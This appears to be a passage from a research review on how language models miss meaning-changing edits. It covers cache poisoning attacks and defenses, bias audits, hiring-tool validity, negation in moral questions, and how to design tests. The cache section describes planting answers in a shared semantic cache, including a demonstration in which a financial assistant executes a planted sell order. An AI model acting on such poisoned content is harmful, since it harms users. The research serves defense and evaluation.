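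The guarantee also treats the model's own answer as correct. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), 62–92% of the answers that a vCache-style system reused were wrong, mainly because the model had got them wrong, so the figure does not measure how often the cache confused two questions.

### Planting an answer for someone else

In the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker and the victim share a cache. The attacker sends a specially written question, and the service stores the model's answer. The victim later asks an ordinary question with a different meaning. If the vectors for the two questions are close enough, the victim receives the answer stored for the attacker's question.

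The attacker has to predict roughly what the victim will ask, but doesn't alter the victim's question or edit the cache directly. They don't need to know the threshold or the model that produces the vectors, because they can practice on a public model and use response times to tell whether the service reused an answer.

The researchers planted a malicious entry for each of 50 ordinary questions. The table gives results for the more practical version of their attack, which makes fewer requests to the target.

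| Target | Victim's question matched the planted entry |
|---|---|
| GPTCache | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 86.7% |

Without an attack, none of the questions matched a malicious entry. GPTCache answered 77.1% of the victim's questions with a response that followed the attacker's instructions. For the two commercial services, the paper reports only the matches. The researchers played both attacker and victim, and said they were informing the developers.

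Keeping the vector model secret gives limited protection. The attack matched in 50–87% of cases when the attacker practiced on a different model from the target's, and in 92–94% when the models were the same.

The danger is greater when a model can take actions. In a test of models that choose software tools, the attack cut the share of correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant about market news. The cache returned a planted response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, which the assistant carried out.

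*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related attack that also plants answers for other users. Two groups have now shown that the weakness can be exploited, though only in their own tests.

### Checking the answer as well as the question

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from planting answers for another. It also removes much of the benefit of caching, because users can no longer share answers and the service has to store duplicates. A defense with less overhead adds a secret string to every question before computing its vector, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests this lowered the attack's match rate by at most 21 percentage points.

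*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing answers as well as questions. When two questions match, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer. The cache compares these with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer and reuses the stored answer only if they are similar. An attacker can word a planted question freely, but a harmful answer usually has to differ from the correct one.

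The next table shows how often four attacks matched the victim's question, counting only cases where the attacker had already planted the intended answer. The last row gives the share of harmless paraphrases that still received a stored answer.

| | No defense | Perplexity filter | Language model as judge | LaCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 80% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack, version 1 | 91% | 87% | 47% | 4% |
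| Version 2 | 95% | 93% | 44% | 1% |
| Version 3 | 97% | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| Harmless paraphrases reused | 100% | 95% | 99% | 93% |

LaCache stopped far more attacks than the other defenses but reused slightly fewer answers. The extra check took about 69 milliseconds, and the cache still saved an estimated 73–97% as much computation as usual. When the researchers designed attacks specifically to defeat LaCache's comparison, 4 of 200 succeeded with one method and none with the other.

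An attacker can succeed more often by delaying the harmful part of the answer. When the planted answer began correctly and turned malicious later, 17% of all attempts succeeded. In most of these cases, the user would have seen the correct answer first, and the rest often contradicted it.

Liang and colleagues also prove that LaCache detects attacks with high probability, but only if the planted answer differs substantially in meaning from the correct one and the difference appears in the opening words. They argue that subtler misinformation is harder to plant and of limited use to an attacker. This argument seems too optimistic for medical advice, where a wrong dose or a missing "not" could do serious harm. LaCache compares answers by their vectors, so it could miss such a change for the same reason that the cache confused the two questions.

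## How ignored evidence hides bias from evaluators

Undersensitivity can mislead honest evaluators as well as help attackers. Bias tests usually look for differences in how a model treats two groups. A model may show few such differences, and so look fair, only because it ignores the evidence about each person. It can also look fair when it ignores the evidence about one group and uses the evidence about the other.

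### What a swap test leaves out

A swap test changes the name on a résumé from one typical of group A to one typical of group B but keeps the applicant's qualifications the same, so it can't show whether the qualifications affect the score. For example, a model that scored résumés only by length would pass.

To find out whether qualifications matter, the evaluator also needs an edit that should change the score, such as removing a degree that the job requires. Let *s(q, g)* be the score for an applicant with qualifications *q* and group marker *g*. A swap test checks that

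*s(q, A)* = *s(q, B)*.

A competent model should also satisfy

*s(q*⁺*, A)* > *s(q*⁻*, A)* and *s(q*⁺*, B)* > *s(q*⁻*, B)*,

where *q*⁺ includes a required qualification that *q*⁻ lacks. The evaluator has to check both groups, because a model could use qualifications in one and ignore them in the other.

### An invented example with equal selection rates

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 qualified and 50 unqualified, and a hiring model makes these selections:

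| | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Auditors often compare groups by their *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Here both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible value. But being qualified raises an applicant's chance of selection from 20% to 80% in group A and makes no difference in group B, where the chance is 50% either way.

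The selection rate hides this because it averages over qualified and unqualified applicants:

- Group A: ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50%
- Group B: ½ × 50% + ½ × 50% = 50%

Compared with their counterparts in group A, qualified applicants in group B lose 30 percentage points and unqualified ones gain 30, so the differences cancel out. Other measures reveal the problem but require more data.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Data needed |
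|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | Each applicant's group and the decision |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 50% | The same, plus who is qualified |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 50% | The same, plus who is qualified |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% | Which of the selected applicants are qualified |
| Effect of being qualified on the chance of selection | 60 points | 0 points | The same, plus who is qualified |

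Comparing error rates between groups is enough in this example, but not always. If the model selected 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants from both groups, the groups would have the same values in every row. Only a check within each group, such as the last row, would show that qualifications had no effect.

Whether a swap test detects the problem depends on its cause. If the model reacts to the names themselves, changing group A applicants' names to group B names would reverse the decision for at least 15 of the 50 qualified applicants and 15 of the 50 unqualified ones. An evaluator who compared the decisions person by person would notice, but one who compared only the average selection rate before and after the swap would see 50% both times.

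Suppose that group B's applicants more often have foreign degrees, which the model ignores. Changing an applicant's name doesn't change the degree, so the model could pass even the person-by-person test. To find this bias, an evaluator would have to add and remove foreign degrees and check whether the score changes.

Evaluators also need a reference judgment of who is qualified, and company records rarely provide a good one. Past hiring decisions may contain the bias that auditors are looking for, and job performance is known only for people who were hired. Minimal pairs partly solve this problem, because an auditor who doesn't know how good an applicant is can still be fairly sure that the same applicant without a required license is a worse candidate.

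### What New York City requires auditors to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023).

*The Rules of the City of New York* list the minimum calculations an auditor must make. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score, then compares the share of each group that scores above it. The auditor also reports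 how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

None of these calculations uses the applicants' qualifications. The model in the invented example would have an impact ratio of 1.0, and a tool that picked applicants at random would come close to 1.0 in a large enough pool. One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the required audit does not include checking whether that score is related to the job.

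Impact ratios can also make an accurate tool look worse than an inaccurate one. If 60 of group A's 100 applicants and 40 of group B's 100 were qualified, a tool that selected exactly the qualified applicants would have an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. That gap may still deserve attention, for example if group B had less access to the required training, but it would not mean the tool had assessed anyone incorrectly.

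The rules set a minimum, so an auditor may also measure accuracy. They do not require a tool to reach a particular impact ratio. The city attaches no consequence to the ratio of 0.33 for Asian women in the culture-fit example.

### Hiring tests that change qualifications as well as names

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested résumé edits that change a candidate's qualifications and edits that don't. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They made worse versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and better versions by adding one to three preferred ones. For a separate test, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies names or awards that suggested Black or White men or women.

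Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could choose a candidate or abstain. In the study, *criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs on which a model correctly chose the better candidate, and *discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs on which it correctly abstained. The equal pairs work like a swap test because only wording and group markers differ.

The table shows results for software engineering jobs when the researchers started from real résumés that people had posted on Reddit.

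| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained although one was better | Abstained when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 13% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83% | 17% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 21% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 57% | 98% |

Judged only on equal candidates, Llama 3.3 70B looks as fair as DeepSeek 3.1 and fairer than GPT-5. But it abstained on more than half of the pairs in which one candidate was better, so much of its apparent fairness could come from abstaining too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same on equal candidates but usually detected real differences, a contrast with Llama that a swap test could not reveal.

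The models chose the better candidate less often when the résumés were more alike. When generated résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87–93% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 44–50%. When they differed by three, the rates were 99% and 76–88%. A single qualification may often decide who gets a popular job, although nobody knows how often.

Some of these errors are debatable. The edited qualifications included soft skills such as "passion" and "curiosity", and a recruiter might reasonably rate two candidates equally even if only one résumé mentions passion. Models did slightly worse on soft skills than on educational credentials (81% against 85%). For most models, over 80% of the errors were abstentions, which Castleman and colleagues consider safer than rejecting the better candidate because a person can then review the case. Abstaining is safer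 only if someone does review the case, and many screening systems do not let the model abstain.

When forced to choose between equal candidates, most models did not select the groups equally often. White men had the lowest selection rates, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model choosing at random would also show no difference, so this result is reassuring only because GPT-5 also did well on pairs of unequal candidates.

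The study did not find the pattern described in the invented example. When one candidate was better, models made errors at similar rates for all four groups. Qualifications therefore seem to have counted about equally across the groups, at least in résumés that listed them in the same way. The study did not test whether models overlook qualifications that one group tends to describe differently.

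Castleman and colleagues present their method as a way for auditors to measure validity and fairness under rules such as New York City's Local Law 144. Auditors could use it that way, but the city requires them only to calculate group differences.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for a system that appears unbiased because it cannot tell candidates apart. He tested the free versions of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. In one experiment, they rated three invented résumés from 1 to 100 under 18 names. Every version tested gave the three résumés clearly different ratings, but the résumés themselves differed widely, from a senior finance manager seeking a director's job to a call-center manager applying to be a senior vice president.

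A second, harder experiment used résumés that did not suit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A model can therefore pass a rough check that it responds to qualifications but still miss the distinctions that matter for a particular job. Webster recommends testing for both bias and competence before anyone uses such a system.

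### When the correct answer depends on the group

A swap test assumes that group membership should not affect the output. This is true of most hiring decisions, but sometimes a person's sex, religion or ethnicity changes the correct answer. The compulsory military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. In such cases the swap is a meaning-altering edit, and a test that favors unchanged outputs rewards undersensitivity.

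In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness questions for language models and concluded that 32 were based on treating all groups alike. They then wrote eight sets of their own, each with 1,000 questions where groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they should get the same answer.

One legal question is whether a clothing store that bans headwear might refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, a hijab or either. The answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. Another is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Presbyterians, to Reform Jews or to neither. The answer is Reform Jews.

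The researchers use two scores. On questions where the groups differ, let *R* be the number of times the model picks the right group, *W* the number of times it picks the wrong one and *S* the number of times it says that they are the same. On questions where the groups do not differ, let *N* be the number of times it picks a group anyway. Then

difference awareness = *R* / (*R* + *W* + *S*)

contextual awareness = *R* / (*R* + *N*).

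Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group on 200 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would score one third on both, and a model that always treated groups alike would score zero on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B looked the fairest on two popular tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

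The researchers tested four kinds of instruction that others had proposed for reducing bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Even factual answers changed, so that a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to ignore synonyms and the models began to miss antonyms.

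Difference awareness counts picking the wrong group and answering that there is no difference as the same error, so these scores measure more than undersensitivity. Half of the question sets also depend on values, such as which of two insults is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A low score on those sets may reflect different values from the researchers' rather than a missed fact. The factual sets are stronger evidence, although the legal one has only 66 distinct scenarios, which the researchers reworded to reach 1,000 questions.

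### Race and sex added to medical questions

In medicine, it can be hard to say whether a patient's demographic group should affect the answer. Purkayastha and colleagues also ran a demographic swap on the 150 exam questions and six models from their test of self-generated counterfactuals, described earlier. They put a sentence before each question that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and compared the answer with the one given without it. The answer differed in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

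It is unclear how many of these changes show bias. The added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 unless the software found an age in the right place, so it sometimes contradicted the question. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old White man and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B changed its answer for four of the six descriptions in that case, but the confusing prompt could explain this as easily as race or sex. The models also ran at a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, and the paper does not report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same.

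Unchanged answers are also hard to interpret. The paper's example of a robust response comes from a question about how to analyze a study's results, which involves no individual patient. MedGemma gave the same answer under all six descriptions. A model that recognized the description as irrelevant should do this, but so would a model that skipped the first sentence of every prompt.

The other half of the study helps to separate these possibilities.

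| Model | Answer changed after race and sex were added | Successful edits that made a different answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.3% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 48.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 59.3% | 18.0% |

MedGemma was best on both measures, so its stability probably does not come from ignoring clinical facts. The DeepSeek model had the second most stable answers but was the worst at finding a clinical change that would lead to a different answer. An evaluator who ran only the demographic swap would have missed that weakness. The figures in the middle column average 36%, while the overall figure is 20.3%, so they must measure something different, perhaps the share of questions on which at least one description changed the answer.

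### Moral questions with "should" and "should not"

Evaluators also test what a model approves of by asking whether it agrees with a statement. If the model ignores a "not" in the statement, they can misjudge its views. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model receives either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and replies whether it agrees.

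Two further versions used longer sentences, such as one saying that he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. The researchers tried each version 30 times, which gave 16 × 14 × 4 × 30 = 26,880 responses, then removed the few that their software could not read.

To compare versions, the researchers converted each reply into a judgment of the action. Agreeing that he should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. If *P_f* is the share of replies that endorse the action under version *f*, the *Negation Sensitivity Index* (NSI) is

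NSI = max *P_f* − min *P_f*,

taken over the versions being compared. It is 0 if the endorsement rate is the same in every version and 1 if it goes from 0% to 100%. Despite its name, a *high* NSI can mean that a model is insensitive to negation, because a model that ignores "not" will give the same reply to opposite statements.

The four small models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with the "should" wording 76% of the time and the "should not" wording 77% of the time. On average, adding "not" had almost no effect on their replies. But disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action, so their endorsement rate rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". That rise could be mistaken for evidence that forbidding an action made the models approve of it.

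The next table converts the published endorsement rates back into replies. A model that agrees with "should" 25% of the time would, if its replies were consistent, agree with "should not" 75% of the time.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Consistent rate for "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 76% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 75% |
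| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 63% |

Elkins and Chun summarize this with a signed measure, *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1, where *p*₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*₁ the rate with "should not". It is zero if a model's replies are consistent, negative if the model disagrees with both statements too often and positive if it agrees with both too often. The small models scored −0.54, the American ones −0.08 and the Chinese ones +0.16. For two versions of one statement, the NSI is the same number without its sign, so a model that rejects everything gets the same NSI as one that accepts everything.

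An evaluator could also wrongly conclude that a model is unprejudiced. For example, an auditor might ask a small model whether it agrees that landlords should reject tenants from a certain ethnic group, and record it as unprejudiced when it disagrees. If the model would also disagree that landlords should *not* reject those tenants, its first reply was not evidence of its views. An auditor who asked both questions but checked only whether the replies stayed the same would find the model very stable.

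The averages hide large differences between dilemmas. In the robbery case, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time. Consistent models would therefore have agreed with "should not" 48% of the time, but the small models never did. The American models were even less consistent, agreeing with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2% of the time, instead of 60%. In a case about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These replies are perfectly consistent by the paper's own measure, although the paper takes them as a sign that the models ignored the negation.

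### How much of the endorsement was real

Disagreeing with the statement that someone should not rob a store is weaker than saying that he should. A person might think the robbery excusable but not required, or might reject the question. To interpret the models' answers, two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the short explanation that followed each answer. A project leader settled the annotators' disagreements.

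Of 102 responses that the automatic conversion had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed it. The error rate was highest, at 46%, for the longer negated sentences. Disagreement with "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store" may only mean support for saving the daughter, not for robbing the store.

After the correction, the large rise disappears. Elkins and Chun estimate that, across all models, genuine endorsement was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Under negation, it was similar for the small, American and Chinese models, at 32–36% in the annotated sample. The small models' replies were still inconsistent, but this mostly did not mean that they approved of robbery.

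The explanation contradicted the reply in 26 of the 198 responses (13%). The rate was 32% for the small models and under 5% for the other two groups. The response format may have contributed, because the models had to reply before explaining. A small model might miss the "not", reply "disagree" to reject robbery, and then explain that robbery is wrong. Its explanation would then be a better guide to the model's position than its reply. In the medication questions, the rationale was often right and the answer wrong.

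Elkins and Chun also tested whether a language model could replace the annotators, who sorted responses into five categories: support, opposition, permissible but not required, uncertain, and refusal to answer. GPT-4o mini chose the same category as the annotators for 81% of responses, but it never marked a response as uncertain or as a refusal. The researchers had planned to judge it by its average F1 score over all five categories. F1 combines how many of a category's responses the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. GPT-4o mini scored about 0.88 on both support and opposition and zero on the other three, so its average was 0.35, half of the 0.70 they required. GPT-5 mini sorted every response into support or opposition. An audit that relied on either judge could report that a model held a firm moral view when it had expressed uncertainty or refused to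 answer.

Most commercial models were steadier than the small models, whose NSI ranged from 0.64 to 0.86. Over all four versions, the NSI was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash and 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.71, fell within the small models' range. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1's NSI from 0.47 to 0.20. These figures include the longer sentences, which change more than the negation, and use the uncorrected endorsement rates, so they are better for rough comparisons between models than for estimating how often any one model misses a "not".

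*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a related preprint, covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions on the same kinds of dilemma. It reports that some models endorsed actions 80–97% of the time when asked whether someone should *not* take them. It converts replies into endorsements in the same way, so that figure probably needs a similar correction.

Neither audit tested whether models follow instructions. In the dilemmas, models gave opinions about what another person should do, and Elkins and Chun chose cases where people disagree about the answer. By contrast, a company that tells its customer-service model not to issue refunds has given it a clear order. How consistently a model answers about the repairman doesn't show whether it would obey that order.

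## Testing whether a model registers changes that matter

A test for undersensitivity needs small edits that change the correct answer, and a score that a model can't get by giving the same answer before and after the edit. Most of the method comes from two papers published in 2020.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) hand-edited questions from ten existing test collections, usually so that the correct answer changed. They called the edited versions of a question a *contrast set*, and counted a model as consistent on a set only if it answered the original and every edited version correctly. In one collection, a model had to label a sentence about two photographs as true or false, and one edit changed "two" dogs to "three". The model was right on 76% of the originals and 61% of the edited versions, but consistent on 30%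 of the sets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted ideas from software testing. They used *invariance tests*, where an edit such as a typo should leave the output unchanged, and *directional tests*, where an edit should change the output in a known way. In one directional test, they changed a name in one of two duplicate Quora questions, so that the questions no longer meant the same thing. BERT still labelled 35% of these pairs as duplicates.

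Some directional tests don't detect undersensitivity. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counted a failure only if the model then rated the tweet as clearly more positive. A model that ignored the added sentence would pass. This lenient rule makes sense for tweets that already have the lowest possible rating, but a test for undersensitivity has to use inputs whose output can change, and count a failure when it doesn't.

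### Writing the pairs

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model on the tramadol rule described earlier, which calls for a lower dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The tester could write three versions of one case:

- In the original, the patient's clearance is 52 and no dose reduction is needed.
- In the meaning-altering version, it is 25 and the correct answer is tramadol.
- In the meaning-preserving control, it is 45 and the correct answer is the same as for 52.

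The control changes the same number as the meaning-altering edit, so it would expose a model that reacts to any change in clearance. Typos and rewordings are also useful controls, but a model could ignore every typo and still overreact to changes in numbers.

The tester should edit details that users will rely on, such as kidney function, pregnancy or a "not" in an instruction, and label each edit by type in advance. Without these labels, an average score can hide a weakness on one type of edit. Gardner and colleagues found that one reading-comprehension model had an F1 score of 68 on questions where they had added a reasoning step, but only 47 where they had changed the order of events.

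Reference judgments should be final before anyone sees a model's answers. They can come from a test program, from people who answer both versions independently, or from a published rule, as in Hou and colleagues' medication questions. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the pairs would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

Testers sometimes assemble pairs from existing records instead of writing them. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) matched medical notes containing an error with correct notes from the same collection. In one collection, two notes could form a pair if they shared at least 60% of their combined vocabulary. Two notes of 100 distinct words each could qualify even if each had 25 words that the other lacked. With so many differences, a tester can't tell which one a model responded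 to.

Paraphrased controls also need checking, because a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) kept a paraphrase only if a model predicted that it and the original each followed from the other. Two people then reviewed 100 of the pairs and judged 99% of them equivalent. The human review matters because the model used for filtering was also the one under test, and a model that ignores "not" could let through a paraphrase that had dropped the word.

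### Running each version separately

The model should receive each version in a new conversation, because if both appear in one conversation, it can find the edit by comparing them. *MamaReason* (2026), a test of diagnosis in pregnancy and childhood, does this with 217 pairs of cases.

Each version also needs several runs, because many models give varying answers to the same question. If a model changes its answer in 10% of identical repeats, a 10% change after a typo is no evidence that the typo mattered. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) includes identical copies in its tests for this reason. Repeats also help distinguish a model that guesses from one that ignores the edit, since guesses vary even when the question stays the same.

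Some responses contain no usable answer. *MamaReason* limits how much a model can write, and if the response has no readable diagnosis, it prompts the model again for one. If the answer is still blank, *MamaReason* counts it as wrong. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a blank doesn't show that the model repeated its earlier answer, so testers should report blanks separately.

### What each measure can show

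The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary models on a set of yes-or-no questions. Half of the original questions have the answer "yes", and every meaning-altering edit reverses the correct answer. The last column covers meaning-preserving controls for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

| Model's behavior | Single questions correct | Pair accuracy | Repeat rate | Changed answer on controls |
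|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Is right 45% of the time, independently on each version | 45% | 20% | 55% | 55% |
| Guesses on the original, then reverses its answer after any edit | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

These models have nearly the same accuracy on single questions. The first model gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its pair accuracy is zero. The last model has a perfect repeat rate and the best pair accuracy, but only the controls show that it reacts to edits whether or not they change the meaning.

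The third row shows why low pair accuracy alone does not prove undersensitivity. If a model is right on a share *a* of the originals and *b* of the edited versions, and its errors are independent, its pair accuracy is *a* × *b*. If both shares are 45%, pair accuracy is about 20%, even if the model takes every edit into account and makes many mistakes for other reasons. On medication questions with a changed fact, Hou and colleagues' averages were close to both the 45% and the 20%. The low consistency on the photograph questions has a similar explanation. Those sets had about two edited versions each, so independent errors would give 0.76 × 0.61 × 0.61, or 28%, against the 30% observed.

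The repeat rate adds information when a question has more than two possible answers. For example, two models might each be right 45% of the time on four-option questions, again independently. After an edit, the first model's wrong answers always match its old answer, so its repeat rate is 55%. The second model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, so its repeat rate is about 18%. Both have a pair accuracy of 20%, but only the first strongly tends to keep its old answer. On yes-or-no questions, the only wrong answer after an edit is the old one, so the repeat rate can't distinguish these two patterns.

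Statistical tests of overall accuracy can miss the failure altogether. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, tested older models on simple logic questions and on rewritten versions, including one set in which a negation reversed the answer. They compared versions with McNemar's test, which uses the number of questions that a model gets right only in the first version, *b*, and only in the second, *c*. Its usual statistic is

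(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the original answers in 100 pairs were evenly split between "yes" and "no", a model that always says "yes" would have *b* = 50 and *c* = 50. The statistic would be zero, so the test would find no difference between versions even though the model had failed every pair.

### How many pairs a test needs

A model can pass a small test by luck. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

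*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Pairs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that asked 10,000 such questions a year would get 100 wrong answers at a 1% failure rate. The repeat rate counts only pairs whose original the model gets right, so if a model is right on 45% of the originals, the test would need about 670 pairs to have 300 that count.

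The calculation also assumes that pairs fail independently. In one of the clinical error study's collections, several pairs could share the same correct note. If a model wrongly flags that note, every pair containing it fails, so 300 pairs built from 30 notes provide much less evidence than 300 separate cases. Running one pair ten times also provides less evidence than running ten different pairs.

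Even a large test covers only the kinds of edit it includes. If a model made no errors in 300 kidney cases, that would be little evidence that it handles pregnancy correctly. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model gets some distinctions wrong, but not that it gets all of them right.

### What can invalidate a test

The most basic problem is that an edit may not change the correct answer, so a model that rightly keeps its answer appears undersensitive. Language models write many of the test edits, and they make mistakes. When Dev and colleagues had a model insert rule violations into records of an AI agent's actions, human reviewers had to revise 14 of the 16 records. The scoring can also be flawed. In the LeetCode study, failing the old tests did not prove that a program solved the new problem.

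An edited question may also be harder than the original. Testers can check this by giving both versions to people who did not write them. Gardner and colleagues scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so added difficulty could not explain the model's drop of nearly 10 points. On one set of reading questions, however, human scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so added difficulty could account for part of the model's 15-point drop.

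A tester can estimate how often a model treats an edit as a typo by running the pairs again with a statement that the wording is correct, as Yan and colleagues did with their altered puzzles. If the model points out the odd wording and asks what the user meant, the tester should put that response in its own category, since it shows that the model detected the change.

Training data can make a model seem worse or better at registering changes than it is. A model trained on only the original question may answer the edited version with the old solution, but one trained on both may answer correctly from memory. Raganato and colleagues tried to limit such effects by replacing "triangle" and "square" with the invented words "marmal" and "wusp" and stating how many sides each had. Accuracy tended to fall slightly, but for most models the difference was not statistically significant. Testers can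 also write new question pairs and keep them unpublished.

Answer options can also reveal the correct answer. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that the first option was correct for 33.7% of 2,816 four-option medical questions, so a model that always chose it would beat the 25% expected from guessing. Pair accuracy is less vulnerable if both versions list the same options in the same order, because a model that used only the options would choose the same one twice and fail every pair.

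Models may also choose "None of the above" too rarely, as mentioned for the drug warnings. Testers can check for this by including equal numbers of pairs in which it is correct before the edit and pairs in which it is correct after.

### Automated graders have the same weakness

A program can score multiple-choice answers, but many tests use a language model to grade free-form ones. The grader may itself overlook a changed number or a missing "not".

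Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, planted errors in answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, for example by changing 1987 to 1887 or replacing a fact with its opposite. People checked that each error deserved a lower score. The researchers also prepared 516 harmless edits that should not have changed the score. The five LLM graders, all of which are now old, missed more than half of the errors on average. The table shows selected results. For graders with a reference answer, an error counts as missed if the flawed answer got full marks, and the last column gives the share of harmless edits that got full marks.

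| Grader and method | Factual errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits not penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, score and explanation | 54% | 25% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a scoring guide | 73% | 33% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference answer | 11% | 4% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference answer | 1% | 5% | 13% |

With the scoring guide, GPT-4 Turbo seemed more reliable on harmless edits but missed more errors. Llama 3 70B appeared excellent at catching errors, but it rarely gave full marks to anything (last column). Graders therefore need to be tested with both harmless edits and edits that introduce errors, just as the models they grade do. Some graders also mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, but counting those cases improved the results only slightly.

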